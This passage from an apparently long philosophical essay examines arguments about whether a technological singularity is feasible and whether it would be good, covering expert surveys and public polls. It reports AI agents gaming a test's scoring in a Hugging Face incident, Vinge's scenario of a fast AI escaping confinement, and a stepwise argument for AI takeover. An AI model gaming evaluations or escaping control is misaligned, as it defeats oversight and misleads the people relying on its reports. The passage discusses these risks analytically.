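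The calculation also depends on the assumption that at most one route works. That is reasonable for suspects, but routes to a goal don't usually exclude each other. If their chances were independent, ruling out two would leave the third's chance at 20 percent.

If the routes tend to succeed or fail together, the failure of the others makes the last one less likely to work. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that ageing is curable at all, and that if it is, each of three approaches has a 40 percent chance of curing it. Each approach again starts with a 20 percent chance of success. If two fail, the chance that ageing is curable falls to 26 percent, and the third approach's chance of success falls to about 11 percent. Linked routes seem closer to the real situation. If drugs, gene therapy and cell replacement all failed, the most likely explanation would be that ageing is extremely hard to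 cure, which would make a superintelligence less likely to succeed too.

### From theories to technologies

Physicists sometimes argue from a lack of alternatives. No foreseeable experiment could test string theory's characteristic predictions, but many physicists trust it, partly because nobody has found another theory that does the same job. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, prove that such reasoning can be sound. They consider a theory H that fits the existing data, and ask whether scientists' failure to find a rival makes H more likely to be "empirically adequate", meaning consistent with all past and future observations.

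They link the two through the unknown number of possible rivals. If scientists search hard for a long time and find none, there are probably few to find. And if there are few, the scientists are more likely to have hit on an adequate theory already. The proof needs five conditions:

- Once the number of rivals is known, the failure to find one gives no further information about H.
- The number of rivals is independent of how difficult the problem is.
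- More rivals never make failure more likely, and more difficulty never makes it less likely.
- More rivals never make H more likely to be adequate.
- For at least two numbers of rivals that scientists think possible, the smaller number makes both failure and the adequacy of H strictly more likely.

Let T be the claim that H is adequate and F the failure to find a rival. Under these conditions:

P(T | F) > P(T)

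The result holds even if there may be infinitely many rivals, as long as scientists aren't certain that there are. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a more general version without assuming that difficulty and the number of rivals are independent.

To prove this, let t_i be the chance that H is adequate if there are i rivals, and f_i the chance that scientists fail to find any of them. The difference P(T and F) − P(T)P(F) is a sum of terms proportional to (t_i − t_k)(f_i − f_k). Fewer rivals raise both t and f, so the two brackets never have opposite signs and the sum is positive.

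The theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size, which can be small. Suppose H has either no rivals or four, with equal probability. H has an 80 percent chance of being adequate if it has no rivals and a 20 percent chance if it has four, so its initial chance of being adequate is 50 percent. If there are four rivals, scientists fail to find any of them 30 percent of the time when the problem is easy and 90 percent of the time when it is hard, and easy and hard are equally likely. When scientists find no rivals, the chance that H is adequate rises from 50 to 57.5 percent, but the chance that the problem is hard rises more, from 50 to about 59 percent. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that a failed search may support the claim that the problem is too hard for scientists more than it supports the theory.

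Van Basshuysen (2015) argues in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] no alternatives argument* that the proof begs the question against empiricists, because it cannot persuade anyone who doesn't already accept that something other than empirical evidence can support a theory. Tushar Menon (2019) argues in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* that the effect is significant only if scientists start with implausibly convenient probabilities for the number of rival theories. Dawid (2021) replies in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the probabilities the argument needs are plausible in a successful research field.

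That reply makes a track record very important. Since the 1980s, particle physicists had argued that only some version of the Higgs mechanism could account for their data, and in 2012 they found a Higgs particle. They could trust the argument because theories of the same family had repeatedly passed tests. Dawid and colleagues concede that philosophical theories have no record of this kind, so nobody can measure how strongly a lack of alternatives supports them. The same is true of claims about a singularity. AI researchers have a record of building systems that sceptics thought were out of reach, but that record supports feasibility directly, and would do so even if there were many other ways to reach G.

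A bigger problem is that the fourth condition may not hold for technologies. Some description of nature fits the observations, so a theory is more likely to be right if it has fewer rivals. But if a goal has few working routes, or none so far, it may be very hard to reach. In that case, each route would be more likely to work if there were more alternatives. The first bracket in the proof then changes sign, and the same algebra shows that failing to find an alternative makes the remaining route less likely to work. If the 80 and 20 percent in the example are swapped, the chance falls from 50 to 42.5 percent.

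Physicists have also written string theory down, and it must agree with a large body of existing data. "A superintelligence that ends ageing" describes a desired result but gives no design to check.

### Trying without believing

A route can be worth trying even if it will probably fail. If doing nothing has a 1 percent chance of reaching G and an attempt has a 2 percent chance, the attempt is rational as long as it uses few resources and does no harm, even though it will probably fail. The doctors who copied the Milwaukee treatment could have been right to try it without believing it would work.

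Even an attempt that makes reaching G more likely can be a mistake if it costs too much. Suppose reaching G would save a million lives, and the attempt raises the chance of reaching it by one percentage point. The attempt would then save 10,000 lives on average, so it would be a mistake if the same money could have saved 20,000 people in other ways. Someone who proposes to bet on superintelligence to repair the climate therefore needs an estimate of the odds, and the failure of climate policy doesn't provide one.

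Believing in success sometimes makes it more likely. In "Is Life Worth Living?" (1895), the philosopher William James imagined a mountain climber whose only escape is a terrible leap. If he trusts himself he may make it, and if he hesitates he will fall. Similarly, confident founders probably raise more money and recruit better engineers. But confidence can only improve the jump, so a climber facing a fifty-metre gap will die even if he believes he can clear it.

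Another defence appeals to the principle that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. It argues that people ought to save everyone from death, so they can. But the same principle also implies that if they can't, they have no such duty. They have to find out whether they can save everyone before they can know whether they have a duty to. They might still have a duty to try, but that implies only that they can try.

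Immanuel Kant used an argument of this kind to defend belief in God. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he held that people have a duty to promote a state in which happiness matches virtue, and that only God could make this possible. He concluded that morality requires people to assume that God exists. But he called this assumption practical faith and did not claim that it was knowledge.

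### What else could the mind be?

Some people defend Chalmers's assumption that a computer could reproduce human intelligence by asking what the mind could be if not a computer. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a similar argument in 1975 that people think in a language-like system of mental symbols. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, his original argument was that the only plausible psychological models of the time presupposed such symbols.

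People do think, so some account of thinking must be correct, but there may be no cure for ageing. Ruling out alternatives is therefore more promising for accounts of thinking than for cures, though the correct account could still be one that nobody has thought of.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder offered an alternative in "What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?" (1995). As the blog post *What else could it be?* (2010) explains, he wanted to answer the question, not to prove that the mind isn't a computer. His example is the governor that James Watt used to keep steam engines at a steady speed. An engineer could do this with a device that repeatedly measures the speed, calculates a correction and adjusts the steam valve. Watt's governor has no such steps. The engine turns a spindle with two weighted, hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and close the valve,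 and when it slows down, they drop and open it.

If θ is the angle of the arms and ω the speed of the engine, then:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r·dθ/dt

Here n depends on the gearing, g is gravity, l is the length of the arms and r is friction. The speed affects the angle continuously, and the angle affects the speed through the valve. Van Gelder argued that the governor neither calculates anything nor contains symbols that represent the speed, and that minds might work in a similar way. He also described a model in which the decision to eat comes from hunger rising and falling over time, without anyone calculating the value of each option.

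Eliasmith (1997), in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, objects that van Gelder defines computation too narrowly. Researchers who model the mind with neural networks call their models computational, as do the psychologists who developed the model of eating. Eliasmith also points out that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, precisely defines a whole class of systems, whereas the governor is only an analogy. Chrisley (1998), in *What might dynamical intentionality be, if not computation?*, notes that van Gelder later conceded that his view doesn't oppose computation in general. The claim that the governor contains no representations is also open to dispute. *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015) recounts how its writer, who had long liked van Gelder's argument, began to doubt it after reading a critique by the philosopher William Bechtel.

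Whether the mind is a computer depends on what "computer" means. Eliasmith quotes a definition of a computer as any physical device whose states cause one another to change, which includes Watt's governor. By this definition, the mind is almost certainly a computer, but so are many things that nobody would expect to think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* describes an extreme version of this worry, the philosopher John Searle's claim that a wall runs every computer program because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matches the program's structure. Defenders of the computational theory reply that something is a real computer only if it would also respond correctly to other inputs. But the more conditions they add, the easier it becomes to imagine a mind that doesn't meet them.

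Fodor later gave a much better argument. Logicians have shown that rules dealing only with the shapes of symbols can lead from true statements to other true statements, and engineers have built machines that follow such rules. If the mind is such a machine, that explains how a physical object can reason. This would be a positive reason to accept the theory even if it had many rivals.

Van Gelder's reply also weakens the case for a singularity less than it might seem to. A computer can solve the governor's equation, and many modern engines have digital governors that do the same job as Watt's. Similarly, even if the mind is not a computer, a computer might still do everything an intelligence explosion requires. In *Theories of structure versus theories of change*, Mitchell expects a full account of cognition to include both computational and dynamical ideas.

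### A safe method because the alternative is ruin

In *On Inevitability*, Borretti describes a similar mistake in thinking about AI safety. He says most people never consider that there may be no safe way to build superintelligence, and instead assume that there must be some narrow path to a good future and start looking for it. He offers no survey to show how many people think this. He concedes that the assumption is probably rational for someone who believes superintelligence is inevitable. A person who must solve an impossible problem or die has good reason to ask whether it is in fact impossible.

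This concession is right about what to investigate, but it doesn't justify the assumption. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a safe method exists. If an unsafe superintelligence would kill a thousand people, an enormous search for that method might not be worthwhile. If it would kill eight billion, the search would be well worthwhile, but the chance of finding a method would still be at most 5 percent. Only evidence about the method itself could change that figure, such as whether researchers can reliably control weaker systems and whether their techniques keep working as the systems improve.

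The same applies to a ban. Even if superintelligence would be ruinous and only a ban could prevent it, a ban might still fail. Borretti therefore needs separate reasons to think that governments could enforce one, and he gives some. There may be no safe method and no ban that would last, and the fact that this would be terrible doesn't make it less likely.

### No proof of impossibility

Nobody has proved a singularity either feasible or impossible, though people who defend its feasibility sometimes point to the lack of a proof that it is impossible. Computer scientists likewise have not proved that there is no fast method for solving every problem whose solutions are easy to check, but most experts believe that no such method exists.

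The lack of a disproof is good evidence only if somebody would probably have found a disproof by now had there been one to find. Let s be the initial chance that a singularity is feasible, and q the chance that, if it isn't, someone would already have proved so. When no proof has appeared, the chance becomes:

s/(s + (1 − s)(1 − q))

Suppose a singularity is given a 50 percent chance of being feasible before considering that nobody has proved it impossible. If there was a 90 percent chance that someone would have found such a proof were a singularity infeasible, the lack of one raises the chance of feasibility to 91 percent. If the chance of finding a proof was only 5 percent, feasibility rises to just 51 percent. The lower figure seems more realistic. Physicists can dismiss every perpetual-motion machine without inspecting it because the law of conservation of energy is well tested, but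 nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence on which to base a proof that a singularity is impossible.

Fisher and Severini say that whether non-biological intelligence is possible is a question "not liable to scientific proof". This seems only half right. Building an undeniably intelligent machine would prove it possible, but no number of failures would prove it impossible, because believers could always say that the next attempt might work. Fisher and Severini describe Searle and Colin McGinn as philosophers who concluded that intelligence has to be biological. If so, machines could never be intelligent, but Bostrom notes that a superintelligence might still come from modified biological brains.

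Some defenders mean only that a superintelligence is logically possible, not that it is feasible. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* accepts that a mind with every intellectual ability at its maximum is logically possible, but replies that nobody knows how to build one. Such a mind might also need so much computing power and time that its solution to climate change would arrive too late. A useful superintelligence would have to ignore most of the information available to it, as people and animals do. This is a good reply to anyone who expects a limitless mind, but it is less effective against Good's version, which requires only a machine that far surpasses people.

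### Faith and wishful thinking

Critics often say that people believe in a singularity for the same reasons that others believe in heaven. Believers in both expect an end to death and suffering and a complete transformation of the world. Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues argued in 2012 that belief in a singularity is "fideistic", meaning that it rests on faith without adequate support from argument or evidence, but they did not conclude that a singularity won't happen. Fisher and Severini list them among several critics who accuse Kurzweil of religious argument. Kurzweil seems to enjoy the comparison, and answered "Not yet" when the makers of a documentary asked him whether God exists.

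The comparison to religion is fair when somebody calls a singularity humanity's destiny. It is less fair to Chalmers, whose premises other philosophers can dispute one by one, or to Cunningham and colleagues, who say which measurements would show whether AI progress was sustaining its own acceleration. A prediction can also resemble a religious hope and still come true, as when vaccination ended smallpox after people had prayed for centuries to be delivered from it.

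The accusation of wishful thinking has similar limits, because a person's motive for believing something doesn't determine whether the belief is true. Motives matter when we have to rely on a person's word. If a forecaster would predict a singularity whatever the evidence showed, the prediction gives us no information. But anyone can check Kurzweil's figures on the price of computing, whatever he hopes for.

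Researchers can also look for signs of wishful thinking. Kelly suggested that people tend to predict that wonderful technologies will arrive just in time for them to benefit. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this in 2012 on 95 predictions of human-level AI and found no such pattern. However, more than a third of the forecasters expected human-level AI 15 to 25 years after their prediction, which suggests that many were following a convention.

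Wishful thinking cannot easily explain why so many people who fear a singularity also think it is feasible. Vinge feared it from the start. Good and Yudkowsky came to fear the superhuman machine they had once hoped for, but neither stopped believing that people could build one. Fear can distort judgement too. Fisher and Severini report that Geoffrey Hinton attributes his worry about human extinction partly to being "mildly depressed".

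Sceptics can have motives too, since many people would like to think that no machine could ever replace them. In 1950, Alan Turing discussed several objections to machine intelligence, including this one, which he called "Heads in the Sand": thinking machines would be dreadful, so let us hope and believe that they are impossible. He thought it too insubstantial to need refuting and suggested that consolation would be more appropriate.

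## Whether a singularity would be good, and for whom

A singularity could end ageing or replace humanity with machines, and thoughtful people have hoped for each. Anyone who says a singularity would be good therefore needs to specify which outcome they expect and who has to benefit for it to count as good.

### Health, wealth and numbers

The simplest case for a singularity is that most lives are shorter and harder than they could be. About 100,000 people die of age-related causes every day. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei hopes that AI will help cure most mental illness as well as most physical disease. In his dream scenario, poor countries' economies would also grow by 20 percent a year. At that rate they would be six times as large after ten years, whereas South Korea's economy took around twenty years to grow that much during its economic miracle.

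*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* points out that enthusiasts rarely explain how superhuman abilities would solve particular problems. Amodei is an exception, since he goes through biology, poverty and government and says what would slow progress in each.

Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines. Today's patients would then become the superhuman minds, so they wouldn't have to rely on a machine's generosity. This is attractive, but it requires links between brains and computers to keep pace with AI. So far, AI systems prove new theorems, while brain implants mainly help paralysed people to move a cursor or speak.

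Bostrom emphasises how many people could live in the future. If Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for a century, then 10^16 people are still to come, or more than a million for everyone alive today. Settling other planets or running minds on computers could allow vastly more. This argument appeals only to someone who thinks it is good to create happy people, as well as to make existing people happy. It also supports survival more directly than a singularity, since people might live on Earth for a billion years without one.

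### What would be left to do

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom supposes that everything goes well and asks what people would do all day. Machines would do all the paid work, and he thinks efforts outside work could become pointless too. Nobody would need to exercise if a pill kept them fit. Parents might even do their children a disservice by raising them if a robot would do it better.

He answers that much would remain. People could feel pleasure, appreciate beauty and do things for their own sake. They could adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do. A machine could put the ball in the hole, but then the golfer wouldn't have played. They would also have purposes that depend on other people. If a man wants his sister to sing at his wedding, no machine can take her place.

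People who want to make a real difference to the world would still lose something. A doctor who loved curing people, for example, would have nobody to cure. That is a weak reason to reject an end to disease, since few patients would choose to stay ill so that she could treat them. A stronger worry is that people would also lose their abilities. In Elon University's *Poll*, American adults expected AI to do more harm than good by 2035 to each of 12 human capacities, including social and emotional intelligence. Their forecast was about ordinary AI, but people would presumably be more tempted to stop practising if a machine did everything better.

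### Machine successors

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to replace people eventually and did not consider this a tragedy. He thought of the machines as humanity's children, which would learn from human culture, surpass their parents and explore the universe while people faded away. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award, made a similar case in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", in which he urged people to prepare for succession instead of resisting it. (He also thinks it is inevitable.)

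The best argument for this view is that a life's value seems to depend on what it is like and what it achieves, not on what it is made of. If a machine could love, understand and create more than any person, then preferring people just because they are human would look like prejudice. Most people already accept that later generations will replace them.

The argument assumes that the machines would have experiences. Bostrom has warned of a future full of technological marvels with nobody there to enjoy them, which he compares to a Disneyland without children. Theories of consciousness differ on how likely this is. Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. She would behave exactly as before, and he finds it implausible that her experiences would fade without her noticing. If he is right, running the right program is enough to make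 a machine conscious. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory instead ties consciousness to the physical structure of the hardware. It implies that an ordinary digital computer would have almost no experience even if it simulated a brain perfectly.

Watching the machines would not settle this, because they would behave the same way under either theory. Without a better test, people who handed the universe to machines would risk ending all experience in it.

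Successors could also be conscious but have goals that nobody would admire. Yudkowsky gives the example of minds that never get bored, which might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever. Moravec could reply that machines brought up on human culture would inherit human interests. This is more plausible now than in 1988, because language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. But a model could learn to describe kindness accurately without being kind.

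Even if the successors' lives would be wonderful, it doesn't follow that people should make way for them. Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light, so machines could build a vast civilisation elsewhere and leave the planet alone. How people disappeared would matter too. Moravec imagined a gentle decline, but if the machines killed everyone, even someone who valued the machines highly could call it mass murder.

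### Extinction and loss of control

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that this is what would happen if anyone built superhuman AI with present methods. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers don't write an AI's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until it behaves well in training, and nobody can read its goals from the numbers.
2. It will therefore probably end up with goals that its makers did not intend. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, and people went on to invent sweeteners that supply none.
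3. A superintelligence with such goals would want the matter and energy that people need, and would want to stop them from building a rival.
4. It would win any conflict with them.
5. Engineers could not learn from their mistakes, because the first serious one would be fatal.

*Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times, 2026) also reports the experts' view that the goals a system learns in training may stop mattering once it can rewrite itself.

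The break-in at Hugging Face is some evidence for Step 2. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part, mainly to find out how a test was scoring them and to game it, according to the Czech site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. OpenAI had presumably not intended them to pursue the score that far. But people noticed and stopped them, so the incident is little evidence either way on Steps 4 and 5.

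Step 3 is more doubtful, because a superintelligence would give up so little by sparing Earth. Yudkowsky replied in a 2024 essay that Bernard Arnault, who then had about $170 billion, wouldn't give a stranger $77, which is roughly the same fraction of his wealth as the fraction of the sun's light that reaches Earth. The comparison isn't decisive, because some billionaires do give money to strangers. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has also suggested that an AI might care about people slightly, which could be enough to save them. Still, Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

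Vinge thought people could not keep such a machine locked up, even if it were no cleverer than a person and merely thought a million times faster. In the 30 seconds a guard took to answer a question, it could do almost a year's worth of human thinking about how to escape.

Vinge also doubted that extinction was the most frightening possibility. He imagined humanlike minds working as components of larger machines, some so single-minded that a person like that would be in a mental hospital today.

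### Power, and people nobody needs

A superintelligence that obeyed its owner perfectly could still be a disaster for everybody else. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed partly because troops would not storm the parliament building, an order that an army of obedient machines would have carried out. Amodei, though very hopeful about medicine, sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace.

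*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgements of 272 experts who answered three rounds of questions in late 2025. They put the chance of a catastrophe from the centralisation of power by 2030 above 10 percent, even if people took practical steps to prevent it. They gave inequality and unemployment the same rating. But their examples of a catastrophe included a loss of $100 billion, which is far less serious than permanent tyranny.

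People could also lose power without a tyrant. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler suggested that governments with advanced technology might decide they no longer needed citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and spending, and that this dependence could disappear through a long series of reasonable decisions to use machines. David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, says in the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that people already delegate life-or-death decisions in war to AI.

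Mechanize's answer to falling wages is redistribution, which could still leave most people rich. If the economy became a thousand times larger and ordinary people received 1 percent of it, they would have ten times as much as the whole world produces now. But they would depend entirely on whoever controlled the other 99 percent.

### Guided by whom, and towards what

Singularitarians accept most of these dangers and say that a singularity would be good if people guided it. That condition is incomplete, because a dictator could guide one too. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a goal called coherent extrapolated volition. A machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and act where those wishes agreed. This avoids making the moral opinions of a few engineers permanent. But better-informed people might still disagree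 about religion, animals or the value of machine minds, which would leave the machine little to act on.

Others would postpone the decision. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord recommends that humanity first make itself safe from extinction and then hold a "long reflection" on what future would be best before doing anything irreversible. Hanson objects that somebody would have to stop everyone else from acting throughout the reflection, and that a world government strong enough to do this might never give up its power. It might also suppress unwelcome conclusions. It seems more reasonable for people to delay only the steps they could not reverse, such as giving machines control of armies, and let everything else continue.

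### Who counts as "us"

People who disagree about whether a singularity would be good may agree about what would happen. The table shows how the same outcomes rate under three standards.

| Outcome | Good for people alive now? | Good for humanity? | Good if all minds count equally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing ends and people stay in control | Yes | Yes | Yes, if machines and animals also do well |
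| People reflect for centuries, then choose well | Many die waiting | Yes | Yes |
| People enhance themselves until nobody is biologically human | Yes, if they survive the changes | Only if descendants of this kind count | Probably |
| Conscious machines replace people who die out peacefully | Possibly | No | Yes, if their lives are good |
| Machines without experiences replace everyone | No | No | No |

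The case for human enhancement divides people who otherwise agree. Vinge's greatest hope was that humans would become their own successors and treat those who stayed unaltered kindly. But he thought that after a few thousand years, even an enhanced mind would be more like a repeating tape loop than a person if it never grew, and might eventually feel no kinship with the person it had been if it kept growing. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar dilemma in a 1973 essay about a woman who has been 42 for three hundred years and is bored with everything. If her character stays the same, she runs out of things that interest her, and if it changes enough, the person who benefits from the longer life is no longer her.

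A person who kept 99 percent of her memories and character each year would have about 0.004 percent of them left after a thousand years. Most seventy-year-olds have little in common with themselves at five and are glad to have grown up, so this loss may not amount to a slow death. Gradual change that a person chooses and understands seems much less like death than sudden change that someone else imposes.

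Enhanced people could not easily settle the question by reporting that they were happy. The philosopher L. A. Paul compares choices like enhancement to becoming a vampire. All the vampires recommend it, but becoming a vampire may have changed what they want.

### Judging what nobody can foresee

Vinge thought the new era would be too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil", which depends on minds being separate and stable. If minds could copy themselves and merge, it might be unclear whether deleting a copy was murder or whether anyone still owned anything. But he also called extinction a bad outcome and immortality a hopeful one, so he evidently thought people could judge some parts of the future.

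If nobody could foresee anything about a singularity, Kurzweil would have no grounds for expecting an end to disease, and Yudkowsky and Soares would have none for expecting everyone to die. Calling the odds even would not be justified either, because the odds would depend on how someone divided up the outcomes. Someone who divides the future into good and bad might give each a 50 percent chance, while someone who adds "much the same" might give each of the three 33 percent, though neither knows more than the other. Bostrom has pointed out that such ignorance would also leave nobody any reason to steer a singularity, because nobody could tell what any action would lead to.

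A weaker version of Vinge's claim is more plausible. A beginner who plays the world chess champion cannot predict the champion's moves, but can confidently predict who will win, because the beginner knows the champion's goal. Optimists and pessimists can both reason this way about a superintelligence. Both expect it to achieve its goals, but pessimists expect those goals to leave out people, while optimists expect them to include human flourishing. Each forecast is only as good as the evidence about the machine's goals.

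That evidence is poor. Pessimists say very few possible goals would leave room for people, but engineers don't choose goals at random. Optimists point out that today's models are usually helpful, but people can still correct those models or switch them off. Either side could also be wrong if a machine reconsidered its goals as it became more capable.

Dividing either outcome into steps can also make it look unlikely. If extinction requires five things to happen, each with an 80 percent chance given the ones before, its chance is only 33 percent, and the same calculation applies to paradise. Yudkowsky objects to such calculations because there may be other routes to the same result, but optimists could also make this objection.

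One real difference between the two sides is that people can recognise extinction without understanding the mind that caused it, but might be unable to tell whether a strange new civilisation was a paradise. This makes extinction easier to judge, but not more likely. The evidence allows a wide range of estimates, but near-certainty in either direction seems unjustified.

### What researchers expect

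AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times. It asks them to assign probabilities to five possible long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task, from "extremely good", such as rapid growth in human flourishing, to "extremely bad", such as human extinction. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 68 percent of respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. But 48 percent of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, and 59 percent of the pessimists gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5 percent chance. The question's examples are based on human welfare, so a researcher who agreed with Moravec would have had trouble answering it.

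In 2023, AI Impacts also asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of 1,321 answers was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI Impacts asked about these outcomes again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median of 1,489 answers had risen to 10 percent and the mean to 18 percent, according to SMARTmania. The rise in the median may exaggerate the change in opinion, because many people answer in round numbers and a small shift can move the middle answer from 5 to 10.

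Individual estimates varied widely around the average. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers in the later survey gave 1 percent or less, and a quarter gave 25 percent or more. For the mean to reach 18 percent, the most worried quarter must have averaged at least 36 percent. Still, about three-quarters of the researchers gave at least 1 percent and so did not consider the danger negligible. Hanania, whose post Mechanize sponsored, therefore goes too far in concluding that the field "can’t agree on anything".

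Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied to the later survey, and those who did may be unusual. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may overrepresent people optimistic about the field's potential. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 survey, while Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust the method is because of misunderstandings. Selection can affect the results, as when the audience at a public Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean of 50.5 percent in answer to a similar question.

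The wording of a question also affects researchers' forecasts. In 2023, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but the same chance of being able to automate every occupation only by 2116. Machines that could do every task better than people could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many researchers did not consider their answers carefully.

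More recent samples are smaller or more selective. The publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 48.5 percent expected a good long-run effect on humanity and 29.1 percent a bad one. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 10 points. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study for OpenAI, found that 98 percent of the scientists who answered its survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. All of them used ChatGPT. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) notes that only 250 scientists responded and that the survey measured expectations, not results.

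These surveys show that many informed people take both wonderful and terrible outcomes seriously. They are only weak evidence of how likely each is, because no forecaster has a record of predicting what superintelligences do. They provide no evidence about whether machine successors would be an acceptable replacement for people, since being good at training models doesn't make someone an expert on what is valuable.

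### What the public wants

Most polls are about AI in general, so they reveal little about attitudes to a singularity. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a more relevant poll of 2,000 American adults, conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025. In that poll, 64 percent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI, or at least not until it is proven safe and controllable, while only 5 percent wanted it as quickly as possible. The reasons against it that respondents rated highest were extinction, human enfeeblement and the concentration of power. The main reasons in favour were solving major problems and creating abundance.

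Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* divides the 64 percent into 30 percent who said never and 34 percent who would allow it once it was shown to be safe. Evidence could in principle change the larger group's answer. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against uncontrolled superintelligence and organised the Statement on Superintelligence, which is a reason to check its results against other polls. But its full report (2025) also includes the finding that a majority expected superhuman AI to be developed anyway, which does not obviously help its campaign.

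Other polls from 2026 also find support for caution. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults in the four days to 20 September, 55 percent said slowing AI development would be good and 13 percent said it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Interfax's *Большинство американцев выступают за замедление развития ИИ* reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, in which 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 81 percent said keeping it under human control was very important. According to the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans want to slow AI but not stop it.

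The share of people who view AI negatively depends on the answers a poll offers. In October 2026, a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos found that 57 percent thought AI was bad for society and 42 percent thought it was good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In the Reuters poll, which let people say they were unsure, 39 percent called its effect negative and 11 percent called it positive. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys and finds more negative than positive views in every one. However, 37 percent chose the middle answer when Pew offered one. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and described their views as mixed.

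In the ABC poll, 50 percent said AI was good for them personally and 42 percent said it was good for society, so at least 8 percent thought it was good for them but not for society. Even with present technology, then, the answer depends on whom the question is about. A third saw a high risk of human extinction, while 65 percent saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56 percent in April 2025.

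A poll can show whether people consent to a singularity, even though it cannot show whether these fears are accurate. Anyone who thinks so large a change requires the consent of the people it affects has a reason to object to building superhuman AI now, even if it would probably turn out well. But Americans are only about 4 percent of the world's population, and pollsters cannot ask the people or machines who would live after a singularity.

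## How much risk a good outcome would be worth

Someone who thinks a singularity would be wonderful still has to decide how large a chance of disaster to accept for it. Philosophers and economists have modeled this choice. The largest acceptable risk in their models ranges from under 1 percent to over 97 percent, mainly because they differ about what success would bring and whose lives count.

### Counting only years of life

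Suppose a woman expects to live another 40 years without a singularity and 1,000 years after a successful one, and cares only about how long she lives. If a singularity has a chance x of killing her immediately, it raises her life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,000 > 40

She would therefore accept any risk below 96 percent.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes this calculation from a "person-affecting" view, which counts only the interests of people now alive. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent. That gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years and a risk threshold of 97 percent. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because people will die even if they never build superintelligence, and instead compares humanity to a heart patient considering a risky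 operation.

The threshold depends heavily on how many years people would gain. According to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, it falls to 33 percent if life expectancy rises only from 40 to 60 years, and it reaches 99.996 percent if life expectancy rises to a million years.

Because the model only adds up years, it treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97 percent of people. If the surviving 3 percent lived 1,400 years each, the average would be 42 years, which is more than 40. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked how anyone should respond to such a deal. Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises and leaves out factors such as how the years are distributed. That defence is fair, but it means the model doesn't show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable.

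### The price of waiting

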